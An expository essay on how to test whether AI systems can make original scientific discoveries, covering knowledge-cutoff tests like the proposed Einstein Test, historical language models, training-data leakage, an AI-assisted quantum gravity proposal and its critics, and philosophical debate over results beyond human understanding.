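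The proof that 9/4 is the limit may contain the more original idea. Along the way, the model showed that the number of logic gates needed to check whether all n items in a list are different grows faster than n, by a factor of a power of log n. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, researchers had sought such a bound since the 1970s, and every earlier one had grown only in proportion to n. The argument behind this bound could be useful far beyond matrices. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the result, and two outside mathematicians spotted it in the published paper. Someone who forms a new concept also has to recognize that it is worth keeping, which people did in this case.

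## Tests that cut off a model's knowledge at a past date

It is hard to judge how original the proofs of 2026 are, because the models that found them had read much of modern mathematics. A frozen-knowledge test tries to ensure that the model can't have read the answer. The model learns only what people knew before a past date, and then has to make a discovery that people made later.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a language model on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it found general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on a feature in Nature, reports that Hassabis thinks this could test for general AI. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (虎嗅网, 2026) discusses another of his versions, in which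 the model's knowledge stops in 1901 and it has to find special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905.

These are quite different targets. Physicists in 1901 faced an open contradiction. In Newton's mechanics speeds add up, so someone moving toward a lamp should measure faster light, but Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light a fixed speed. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for a difference in the speed of light and found none. In 1911, however, Newton's theory of gravity agreed with nearly every measurement, and its main defect was that it contradicted special relativity.

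### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld turned the idea into a procedure, which they call the Einstein Test.

1. The builders submit the system's architecture, specification and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. It assembles everything people knew up to that discovery and nothing from after it. The system may train on this material and consult it during the test, but it has no other outside knowledge.
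3. The testing team directs the system to the unsolved problems of the time. It must not draw attention to facts that only hindsight shows to be important.
4. Human experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that people of the time had done or could have done, the experts supply the result. If the experiment was impossible then, they say so, and the system may propose another approach, which the experts must have someone carry out.
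5. The test ends when the system announces success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The committee chooses after the builders have submitted their design, so nobody can tailor a system to relativity. The research assistants also make the test fairer than one based only on old books, because they let the system get new measurements, as a scientist would.

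Neutral guidance is hard to provide because a question can reveal part of the answer. For special relativity, the proposers suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But Einstein deduced this effect from his theory, and nobody measured it until 1938, so the question would give the system one of the theory's most surprising results.

Benrimoh and colleagues deliberately leave some decisions to historians of science, AI experts and scientists in the relevant fields. These include how much time and computing power a system may use, and how many discoveries it must reproduce to pass. They also propose a version in which a system has all current knowledge and must make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. They expect this version to take much more time and money, and they think reproducing past discoveries would suggest that a system could make new ones.

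### Three historical language models

Nobody has yet run the full procedure. Several groups have trained language models only on old text, but most of these models have other purposes. The table shows three of them, with the number of parameters (weights) and the amount of text in each training collection. The last column gives their scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from school science exams, as reported in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). Most questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%.

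| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Built to test discovery? | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | before 1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion | yes | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | no | 27.9% |
| Talkie | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | partly | 35.6% |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built Machina Mirabilis to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described physical effects to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the thought experiment about an elevator that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model occasionally gave an interesting answer. For example, it explained the photoelectric effect by saying that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905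 proposal that light comes in packets. But Hla reports that the model failed most of the time, and that it usually imitated the language of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

A few good answers are weak evidence of discovery. Many nineteenth-century books described Newton's older theory that light consists of particles, so the model's answer about pulses may have repeated something it had read. The answer may also have been luck. If each of 200 answers has a 1% chance of resembling a later theory by accident, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A careful test would fix the number of answers in advance and count them all.

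*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) cites Hassabis's question and proposes eventually testing whether a model might reach inventions made after its cutoff date, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936. The paper reports more modest experiments. In one, the researchers showed Talkie a few short programs in the programming language Python and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie had never read about digital computers, so this shows some ability to use an unfamiliar notation, but it is very far from inventing the computer.

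Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM for research in the humanities, social sciences and language processing. They didn't ask it for discoveries.

Later work has mostly used such models for other purposes. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to Talkie changed people's views of the past. In a trial with 240 participants, it reduced their tendency to believe that people used to be more moral. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off and examines how to check that such a cut-off has worked.

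One experiment tested something like the step from Kepler to Newton, though without historical text. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. According to 张, the model produced a different wrong law for each system. This shows that a model can learn from orbits without finding the rule behind them. The result is weaker evidence about a frontier model, which can also write down a candidate law, calculate its consequences and try again.

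### Too little old text

Machina Mirabilis scored no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, so its failure to discover relativity is hardly surprising. Its score was low partly because some questions mention things unknown in 1900. But Qwen3-4B, a small modern model with only slightly more parameters, scored 51.6%, and frontier models are far stronger than Qwen3-4B.

Historical models are weak partly because little old text exists in digital form, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens. The old text also comes from scanned pages, and the software that converts the scans into characters makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of the same text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts facts from the present.

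To find out how much the old text holds Talkie back, its developers trained a twin with the same design and the same amount of compute, but on modern web pages. Talkie did worse on standard tests, though about half the gap disappeared once they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. A twin would also be a useful control for a discovery test. If the modern twin couldn't explain relativity well even after reading about it, Talkie's failure to derive it would be little evidence that Talkie lacked originality.

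Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. They expect this to be enough to train a model like GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. Such a model would be much better than Talkie but still far weaker than the models that proved theorems in 2026.

Reinforcement learning might close some of this gap. Developers could train a historical model on millions of mathematical exercises that a computer can check, which would teach it to reason without telling it any later physics. They would have to choose the exercises carefully, because problems about the geometry of curved spaces would be a strong hint about general relativity.

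Language also limits these tests. Einstein published his early papers in German, while Talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English. A model restricted to English would lack much of what Einstein and his colleagues read.

### Leaks from the future

Even a small amount of later text can ruin a test. If one token in a million of Talkie's training text came from after 1930, that would be 260,000 tokens, roughly two books. Two popular books on relativity would be more than enough to ruin a test on that subject.

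Such leaks do happen. An early version of Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as the president who took office in 1933 and list laws he had signed. The full version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases. Some documents are misdated, and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. Luo and colleagues also removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, but still consider it hard to eliminate every leak.

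More information from after the cutoff can leak in when developers turn a model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to grade Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They concede that this gave Talkie some modern habits, and an early version spoke in lists afterward. Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach, training their model to answer from passages written before 1913. Apart from common function words, each answer could use only words from its source passage. A modern model still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked.

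To see whether a cut-off has worked, researchers measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from different years. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

If a model gives a 50-byte description a probability of 2^(−60), its surprise is 60/50, or 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature. It rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat.

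This is reassuring about most of the training text, but an average over thousands of events can't rule out one leaked chapter on relativity. The rise may also not come from the cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* reports that surprise also rose in models trained on older text with no 1840 cut-off, including one whose training data contained the test chronicle. The chronicles' subjects and style may become less familiar over time to any model trained on older text.

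Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 is much easier than training a new one, but Yakura and colleagues warn that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite famous discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, which allows researchers to test the strongest models available. However, a model trained on many accounts of a discovery may still recognize it, and researchers can't easily tell when this has happened.

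### The hard step in general relativity

Even if researchers solved all these problems, they would still have to decide which part of the discovery to test. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a philosophy-of-science paper by Zahavy of Google DeepMind, argues that the hard part of general relativity was choosing its axioms, and that current language models can't do this.

He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from given premises. Induction is finding a general rule in many observations. Abduction is proposing an explanation for something puzzling, often from very little evidence. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but lacks a mechanism for abduction.

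General relativity is a good case for him because there was so little evidence for induction to generalize from. The main known error in Newton's theory was the 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit. Mercury travels about 538 million seconds of arc around the Sun in that time, so the error was about one part in 12 million. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Astronomers had also proposed a simpler explanation, an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.

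Einstein started instead from a fact that everyone knew. In Newton's theory, a falling body's acceleration is

a = (m_g / m_i) × g

where g is the strength of gravity, m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on the body and m_i measures how strongly the body resists acceleration. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to within one part in a billion, which is why everything falls at the same rate. Newton's theory treats this as a coincidence. In 1907 Einstein imagined a person in a closed elevator that accelerates upward through empty space. If she lets go of some objects, the floor rises to meet them all at the same time, exactly as if they were falling on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, and he made this "equivalence principle" an axiom of his new theory.

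It quickly follows that gravity must bend light. A ray of light takes ten billionths of a second to cross an elevator three metres wide. If the elevator accelerates upward as fast as objects fall on Earth, the light seems to the person inside to drop by about 5 × 10^(−16) metres. That is less than the width of a proton, so nobody could have got the idea from watching light in an elevator.

Other consequences took years. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein reached the final version in November 1915. Zahavy thinks a modern AI system could plausibly do this part, finding the mistake by dropping one assumption after another. He expects it to fail at the 1907 step, because it has never felt itself fall and can't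 imagine the elevator as Einstein did. He proposes training AI systems in realistic simulations where they can act and see what happens. The argument resembles the abstraction barrier, though he thinks only the physical sciences need physical simulation.

He makes a good case that Einstein's axioms didn't come from data, but it is less clear that a mind needs bodily experience to find them. Richard Feynman and other physicists later derived the equations of general relativity by treating gravity as a force carried by a certain type of particle, without using Einstein's elevator thought experiment. Their work shows that other starting points exist, though not that anyone would have found the theory that way first, because they knew what answer they were looking for. A system that proposed thousands of possible axioms, deduced the consequences of each and checked them against Mercury's orbit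 might find one of these starting points.

The essay in 虎嗅网 anticipates this reply. It grants that AI can generate many hypotheses, but argues that AI can't tell which strange one deserves years of work. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but it would take experiments, rather than one historical example, to find out whether models will remain unable to do this.

Zahavy's argument also suggests that 1911 is the wrong year for Hassabis's test. Einstein had already proposed the equivalence principle in a review article in 1907, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light. A model with a complete library from 1911 would therefore have the axiom that Zahavy considers the hard part. If it then found general relativity, it would have done what he thinks AI systems can plausibly do already. A test of his claim would need a cut-off before the 1907 article. Hla's cut-off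 was early enough, but his prompt about the elevator supplied much of the missing idea.

### Discoveries that people are known to have made

A test based on a famous discovery reveals more than is in the prompt, including that a solution exists, that it is worth finding, and that a person could find it with the knowledge of the time. Einstein knew none of this when he was working on gravity, and several of his colleagues thought he was wasting his time.

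Researchers could make the test harder to pass by guessing if they included problems that didn't call for a new theory. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving quite as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly where he had said it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but he was wrong. A system that rejected Newton's theory in both cases would show judgment as poor as one that kept it in both. Ideally, a system would predict Neptune from the evidence of 1845 and conclude from the evidence of 1911 that Vulcan probably did not exist.

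A pass would be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose someone puts the chance that a system can make major discoveries at 50%. Suppose also that a system with this ability would pass 30% of the time, since such discoveries are hard for anyone, while one without it would pass 5% of the time because of leaks or hints. A pass should raise the person's estimate to 86%, but a failure should lower it only to 42%. For a model as weak as Machina Mirabilis, a failure should barely change the estimate, because everyone expected it.

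Rediscovering general relativity wouldn't show that a system is superintelligent, even if no later knowledge had leaked into its training data. Einstein developed the theory in eight years with some help from a friend, so a system that repeated his work would have matched one person. Researchers could learn more by measuring how far past its cutoff date a system can get. If a model with the knowledge of 1900 arrived at the quantum mechanics of 1925, it would have done in one test what took the whole field 25 years. Several results like that would be much closer to the high thresholds for superintelligence than one rediscovery of relativity.

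### Wolf's proposal to use recent discoveries

In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests a way around the shortage of old text. Researchers would test a current model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about yet, and see whether it starts to ask the right questions without access to the answer or the concepts behind it.

He concentrates on questions because of his own career. He was an excellent student but, by his account, a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks most AI benchmarks favor the same kind of student, since they test for answers that somebody already has. He would rather measure whether a model challenges its own training data, explores bold alternatives, makes general proposals from tiny hints and asks questions that open up new research. By this standard, AlphaGo's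 move 37 was a top student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go, while inventing Go would have been a breakthrough like Einstein's.

Wolf wrote that language models hadn't yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. Their mathematical results in 2026 have made that claim out of date, but his distinction between solving problems and posing them still applies, because people posed nearly all of the problems the models solved.

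Wolf's test works with the strongest models, but it has fewer discoveries to choose from. He estimates that only one or two paradigm shifts happen each year, and people may need a decade to recognize them. Recent discoveries can also leak into the training data, because scientists discuss their ideas in talks and earlier papers before they publish the discovery.

In a 2025 case, José Penadés and his colleagues gave Google's AI co-scientist a short introduction to a question whose answer they had not yet published. They had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. The system put the same explanation first on its list. The answer wasn't in anything the system could read, but an earlier paper by the team had already described how these pieces of DNA steal virus tails, so the remaining step was smaller than it first appeared.

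### The quantum gravity proposal of November 2026

The forward-looking version of the Einstein Test avoids leakage entirely because it requires a discovery that nobody has made. AI has already had some successes in mathematics. 张 quotes Mullainathan as saying that AI made a real conceptual advance in May 2026 when it refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős, because it introduced some small new abstractions, but that it still drew on ideas from the literature and hadn't made a leap like Einstein's.

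The most ambitious case in physics so far is the quantum theory of gravity that Chandrasekaran proposed with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model helped develop several of the calculations and proofs. This was not a controlled test, since a specialist worked with the model over several months.

General relativity describes gravity as curved spacetime, while quantum theory describes the other forces and matter. Straightforward attempts to combine them give infinite answers. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) starts with a causal diamond, the region of spacetime between light that spreads out from one event and light that converges on a later one. He solves part of Einstein's equations on the boundary of this region and then applies quantum theory to what is left.

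He measures the size of the region with a "gravitational clock", which follows light from near the bottom of the diamond to its widest part. In the classical theory, the reading along one ray is

reading = r ∫ e^(Ξ(v)) dv

where r is the local radius at the widest part, v marks the position along the ray, and Ξ measures how much gravitational waves have focused the light up to that point. Since Ξ is never negative, waves can only increase the reading. A limit on the clock therefore limits both the area of the region and the waves in it. Chandrasekaran argues that only a finite number of independent quantum states fit under such a limit. From this he obtains the known formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to its area.

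Specialists soon questioned the argument. Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, dated six days after the paper, showed that two main steps are not established. The first is that any states fit under the limit. The uncertainty principle prevents the waves from being perfectly still, and in a simplified version of the theory, the smallest possible focusing grows without bound over shorter and shorter stretches of a ray. Every state in that version then has a clock reading above the limit, so none fit. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory avoids this problem.

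One could subtract the part of the focusing that comes from empty space, as physicists often do with such infinities. But for a simplified clock of this kind, Mogni proved that infinitely many states then fit under any limit above the minimum reading. The proposal needs a number between these extremes. The second doubtful step is the argument that the number is finite, which joins two regions and compares the results. Mogni found that one of the quantities it uses is finite only if the number of states is already finite.

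Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, had already objected that this proof assumes what it sets out to show. Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a rival theory of gravity, concludes that the paper doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity. He also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this type of theory and check the paper against them. They judged that the paper solved one minor obstacle out of 21, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and didn't mention the other seven. He says he didn't check every detail of their work, but Mogni's separate analysis supports his main technical objection.

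The case therefore provides little evidence that AI can make the kind of leap Zahavy describes. Oppenheim says the paper belongs to an old research programme whose original version stalled in the 1980s, though he suggests that AI may one day come up with new approaches of its own. The case does show that a model can help one physicist produce, within months, a long and technical proposal that takes other specialists real effort to assess.

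A forward-looking test is much harder to grade than a historical one, because the correct answer to a historical test is already known. Einstein had no known answer to compare his theory with, but he could still check it against Mercury's orbit. Chandrasekaran's theory reproduces the entropy formula, but that formula comes from other theoretical work, and nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

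Oppenheim suggests three quick checks for future proposals. A theory should obtain the entropy of a black hole by counting its quantum states, keep the symmetry of general relativity (physical results don't depend on the choice of coordinates), and reduce to general relativity where quantum effects are negligible. He thinks Chandrasekaran's paper fails to establish any of these. A theory could pass all three checks and still be wrong about nature, but the checks would let physicists reject many weak proposals before spending weeks on the details.

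## What it means for a result to be beyond human understanding

Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity was difficult, but another physicist could find gaps in it within six days because it used mathematics that specialists already knew. A superintelligent system might produce results that no specialist could follow. "Beyond human understanding" can mean at least five things when people say it of a result.

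| Why people don't understand | Example | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The result is too long to survey | the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem | readers can follow any piece of it, and more readers get through more of it |
| It needs concepts people haven't learned | Einstein's equations of gravity, shown to Newton | readers can follow it after a course of teaching |
| It has no short explanation | a chess endgame table | readers can check any entry, but no summary helps them with the other entries |
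| An opaque method produced it | a protein shape from AlphaFold | people understand and can test the result, but not how the system reached it |
| The human mind can't grasp it | electrons, for a monkey | time and teaching never help, though another kind of mind uses the idea easily |

### Results too long to survey

A surveyable proof is short and clear enough for a person to follow from beginning to end. Surveyability was central to Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy of mathematics. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) explains that he linked it to copying, since people should be able to reproduce a proof and recognize the copy as the same proof.

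The proof of the four-colour theorem is the best-known one that people can't survey. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes a strategy that Alfred Kempe devised in 1879. Kempe supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered a smallest one. He listed six arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in any map. For each, he tried to show that one could remove part of it, colour the rest of the map with four colours and put the part back without needing a fifth. If this always worked, no such smallest map could exist, but Kempe was wrong about one of the six. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken made the strategy work with a list of 1,482 arrangements, which they checked by computer.

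The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem meant changing the concept of a proof. Until then, he wrote, proofs had been convincing, surveyable (a person could read and check the whole argument) and expressible in formal logic. People had surveyed Appel and Haken's general argument, but for one essential step they had only the output of a computer program, which is more like evidence from an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so revere a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. People have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but those reasons come from experience with the machines, not from the proof.

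Still, a mathematician can understand what the program does with any arrangement on the list and knows why that arrangement is there, so the only difficulty is the number of arrangements.

Later proofs are far longer. In 2016 a computer proved a result about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, for which 3² + 4² = 5². It showed that if someone colours every number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, the three numbers in at least one triple will be the same colour. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives the size of this proof as roughly 200 terabytes. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 19 gigabytes of text in 60 years, so reading the whole proof would take more than 10,000 such lifetimes.

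A proof that nobody can survey doesn't show that the theorem is beyond human understanding. Several people together can survey a longer proof than one person can. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, fills about ten thousand journal pages, and different specialists know different parts of it. The same theorem can also have both a short proof and a long one. Thomas Hales's argument about the densest way to stack equal spheres takes a few hundred printed pages plus computer calculations, while the formal version has about half a million lines of code, which expand into hundreds of millions of elementary steps.

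### Concepts that people have not learned

Newton would not have understood Einstein's 1915 paper on gravity, even though it is only a few pages long. He lacked the concepts of a field and of curved spacetime, and the mathematics to describe them. Ten more readers with his education would not have helped him, but a good teacher probably would have.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, separate ideas like these from distinctions that a language model might use but for which people have no adequate concept. For the first kind, they cite earlier work on an "alien space of science", sensible research directions that existing communities are unlikely to think of but could understand once somebody described them. With the second kind, researchers might find the pattern of activity inside the model, switch it on and off, and measure how the model's behaviour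 changes, without being able to say what the pattern represents.

Pierucci and colleagues support this with a counting argument. There are infinitely many finite descriptions, but an idealized model with continuous internal states has a larger infinity of possible properties, so descriptions can't cover them all. This is correct but doesn't show much about real models. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a long enough list could describe any property of them. Nearly all such properties are also arbitrary and useless. They accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions that people can't describe.

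People might be able to learn concepts they lack today, so the lack is weak evidence that they could never form them. For example, Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn the difference in minutes.

### Results with no short explanation

A chess endgame table gives the outcome of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds it backward, starting by marking the positions in which a player is in checkmate. It then marks the positions from which the opponent can deliver checkmate in one move. Next it marks the positions in which every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats the last two steps, working back from the positions it has already marked, until it finds no new ones.

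With seven pieces on the board, some chess wins take more than 500 moves. Long stretches pass without a capture, and strong players can't see what the winning side is trying to do. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who has just learned the game. Anyone can check that a move in the table leads to another position the table lists as won, one move closer to mate. But nobody can state a plan that would let a player find the moves without the table.

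In one sense the table has a short description. The rules of chess and the program that builds the table fit on a few pages, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But getting a move from that description takes an enormous calculation, and people have no explanation they could use at the board.

One way to look for such an explanation is to write longer and longer guides. If ten pages of advice let players win many positions they have never seen, the table has at least a partial explanation. If even a thousand pages help only with the positions printed in them, a usable explanation probably doesn't exist.

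It is hard to be sure that a result is beyond human understanding, because a new concept can make an argument far shorter. In 1987 the logician George Boolos described an inference whose proof in first-order logic, the standard kind, would need more symbols than there are atoms in the known universe. In second-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties, the proof takes about a page. Someone who knew only first-order logic might wrongly conclude that the result had no short proof, because they lacked the concept needed to write one.

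Yu and Jia think it plausible that AI provers are already producing proofs that nobody can shorten much. But a needlessly long proof looks similar until someone tries to simplify it, and current training may well encourage needless length. Gamburd points out that the most important reward in this field is the proof checker's verdict, which doesn't depend on whether people can read the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, who proved the hypothesis with Claude, bets that most of that proof is unnecessary.

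### Clear results from opaque methods

A biologist can easily understand a protein shape that AlphaFold predicts, turn it around on a screen, and compare it with a laboratory measurement. But nobody can explain in detail why the network's weights lead to that shape rather than a slightly different one.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all the elements of it that are relevant to justifying the result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible to know them all. He considers most computer simulations essentially opaque because their calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Claus Beisbart instead proposes a scale, on which a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes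 arise.

Beisbart's version is better in that it includes understanding, since a person can know every detail and still not understand. Humphreys himself quotes an example of this from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data, and someone reading it might never recognize turbulence or temperature.

Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, considers language models opaque in a different way from the four-colour proof. People wrote the proof's 1976 program and knew what each instruction was for. Nobody chose the individual weights of a language model, so even its developers usually can't explain why it tried one approach before another.

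How much it matters that people can't follow how a model found a result depends on whether they can check the result itself. If a model writes a clear two-page proof, a reader can check it without knowing how the model found it. Reading a prediction about a new drug doesn't show whether it is correct, so people need a trial, or a long record of correct predictions of the same kind, before they can rely on it.

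### McGinn's case for cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for a mind's permanent inability to grasp something. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended to grasp it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn thinks it would be surprising if the human mind had no such limits.

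He argues that people are closed to the explanation of consciousness.

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, since otherwise this would be a miracle.
2. People could discover that property only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining their own experience doesn't show them how it depends on the brain.
4. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain why there is experience.
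5. Scientists also infer things they can't observe, such as molecules. But they infer only what they need to explain their observations, and physical observations of the brain need only physical explanations.
6. People therefore can't form a concept of the property that explains consciousness.

McGinn does not think the explanation of consciousness is remarkable in itself. A different kind of mind might find it as ordinary as people find the link between the liver and bile. He calls a problem relatively closed if some minds could solve it and absolutely closed if no possible mind could, and he leaves open which kind consciousness is.

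McGinn thinks greater intelligence alone would not be enough, because even descendants with much larger brains would fail if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. Jerry Fodor described the possibility that people are "smart in the wrong way" in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's work for the London Review of Books.

### Deutsch's case that people can explain anything

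The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He also makes this argument in interviews with Harris (*Surviving the Cosmos*, 2016) and Patel (*David Deutsch*).

1. An explanation is a kind of information.
2. Physical objects can process information in only one basic way, which is the kind of computation that Alan Turing described. With the right program, a universal computer can do all of it.
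3. The human brain is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory and speed.
4. People can increase their memory and speed with writing, computers and, eventually, brain implants.
5. With the right program, people can therefore understand any explanation that another being can.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might have brains suited to comprehending something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that a specialized part of a brain can only compute which signals to send. People could add an artificial device to their own brains that computes the same signals.

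Deutsch can accept McGinn's first premise, since both think consciousness has a natural explanation. They disagree about where concepts come from. Deutsch told Harris that knowledge doesn't come through the senses at all. He thinks people guess at solutions to problems and criticize the guesses, so what they can perceive doesn't limit what they can think of. McGinn partly concedes this when he says mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts without relying on either might solve the problem of consciousness. He thinks such a mind would be very different from ours, but he gives little reason why people couldn't apply their own mathematical ability to the brain.

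Deutsch's argument doesn't show that a person who can run a program can also understand it. A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a person with enough paper could work through a huge calculation by hand without understanding the answer. Deutsch could reply that understanding is also a program, and that a brain running it would understand. But the person would still need a way to get that program into her brain.

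Deutsch guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge needed to learn language and create explanations, but says that nobody could put it there without some kind of surgery on its neurons. If so, the chimpanzee has suitable hardware but is still closed to physics in McGinn's sense, because McGinn defines closure by the ways of forming concepts that a mind already has. Universal hardware therefore isn't enough to refute McGinn. Deutsch also needs the premise that people, unlike chimpanzees, can acquire any program for understanding just by thinking and learning.

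There is some evidence that people could eventually understand any idea. People lived for most of their history without science, and their descendants learned quantum mechanics with much the same brains. This shows that people can fail to understand something for thousands of years and still learn it later. But every example of this kind is an idea that people did eventually learn, so the examples can't rule out ideas that people could never learn.

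### Limits of memory and lifespan

Several people who replied to Deutsch accept that no idea is barred to humans in principle, but argue that limits on the brain's memory and speed are enough to put some ideas beyond human understanding. Patel doubts that people can easily expand either. In the online discussion, one commenter objects that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that having a finite memory in effect prevents a mind from considering some theories at all.

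Deutsch considered an alien whose explanation takes up a terabyte, when a human brain might hold 100 gigabytes. He answered that people could in principle enhance their brains. But at the reading speed used above, a terabyte of text takes more than 50 lifetimes to read. If nobody could shorten the explanation or divide it up, nobody alive today could understand it, even though no law of nature or logic made it incomprehensible to people.

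Enhancement would also change the person who is trying to understand. Another commenter accepts that a version of himself with a much larger brain might understand anything, but doubts that it could explain everything to him as he is now. He compares this to explaining to his kindergarten self why group theory matters for semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols without knowing why.

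These practical limits matter more than the dispute over principle for people who have to judge an AI system's results in the next few years. An explanation that is much too large can look just like one to which people are cognitively closed. One difference is that people can learn small parts of an oversized explanation and see how neighbouring parts fit together. If an explanation relied on a concept that people could never form, even the shortest passage using that concept would remain obscure. Years of failure with short passages would be evidence of closure but wouldn't prove it, since a better teacher or a new idea might still help people understand them.

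### Novelty and learnability

A definition can also start from what an observer actually learns and leave open what she could learn in principle. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended for an observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to her. An artifact could be an aircraft design, a chess strategy or a proof.

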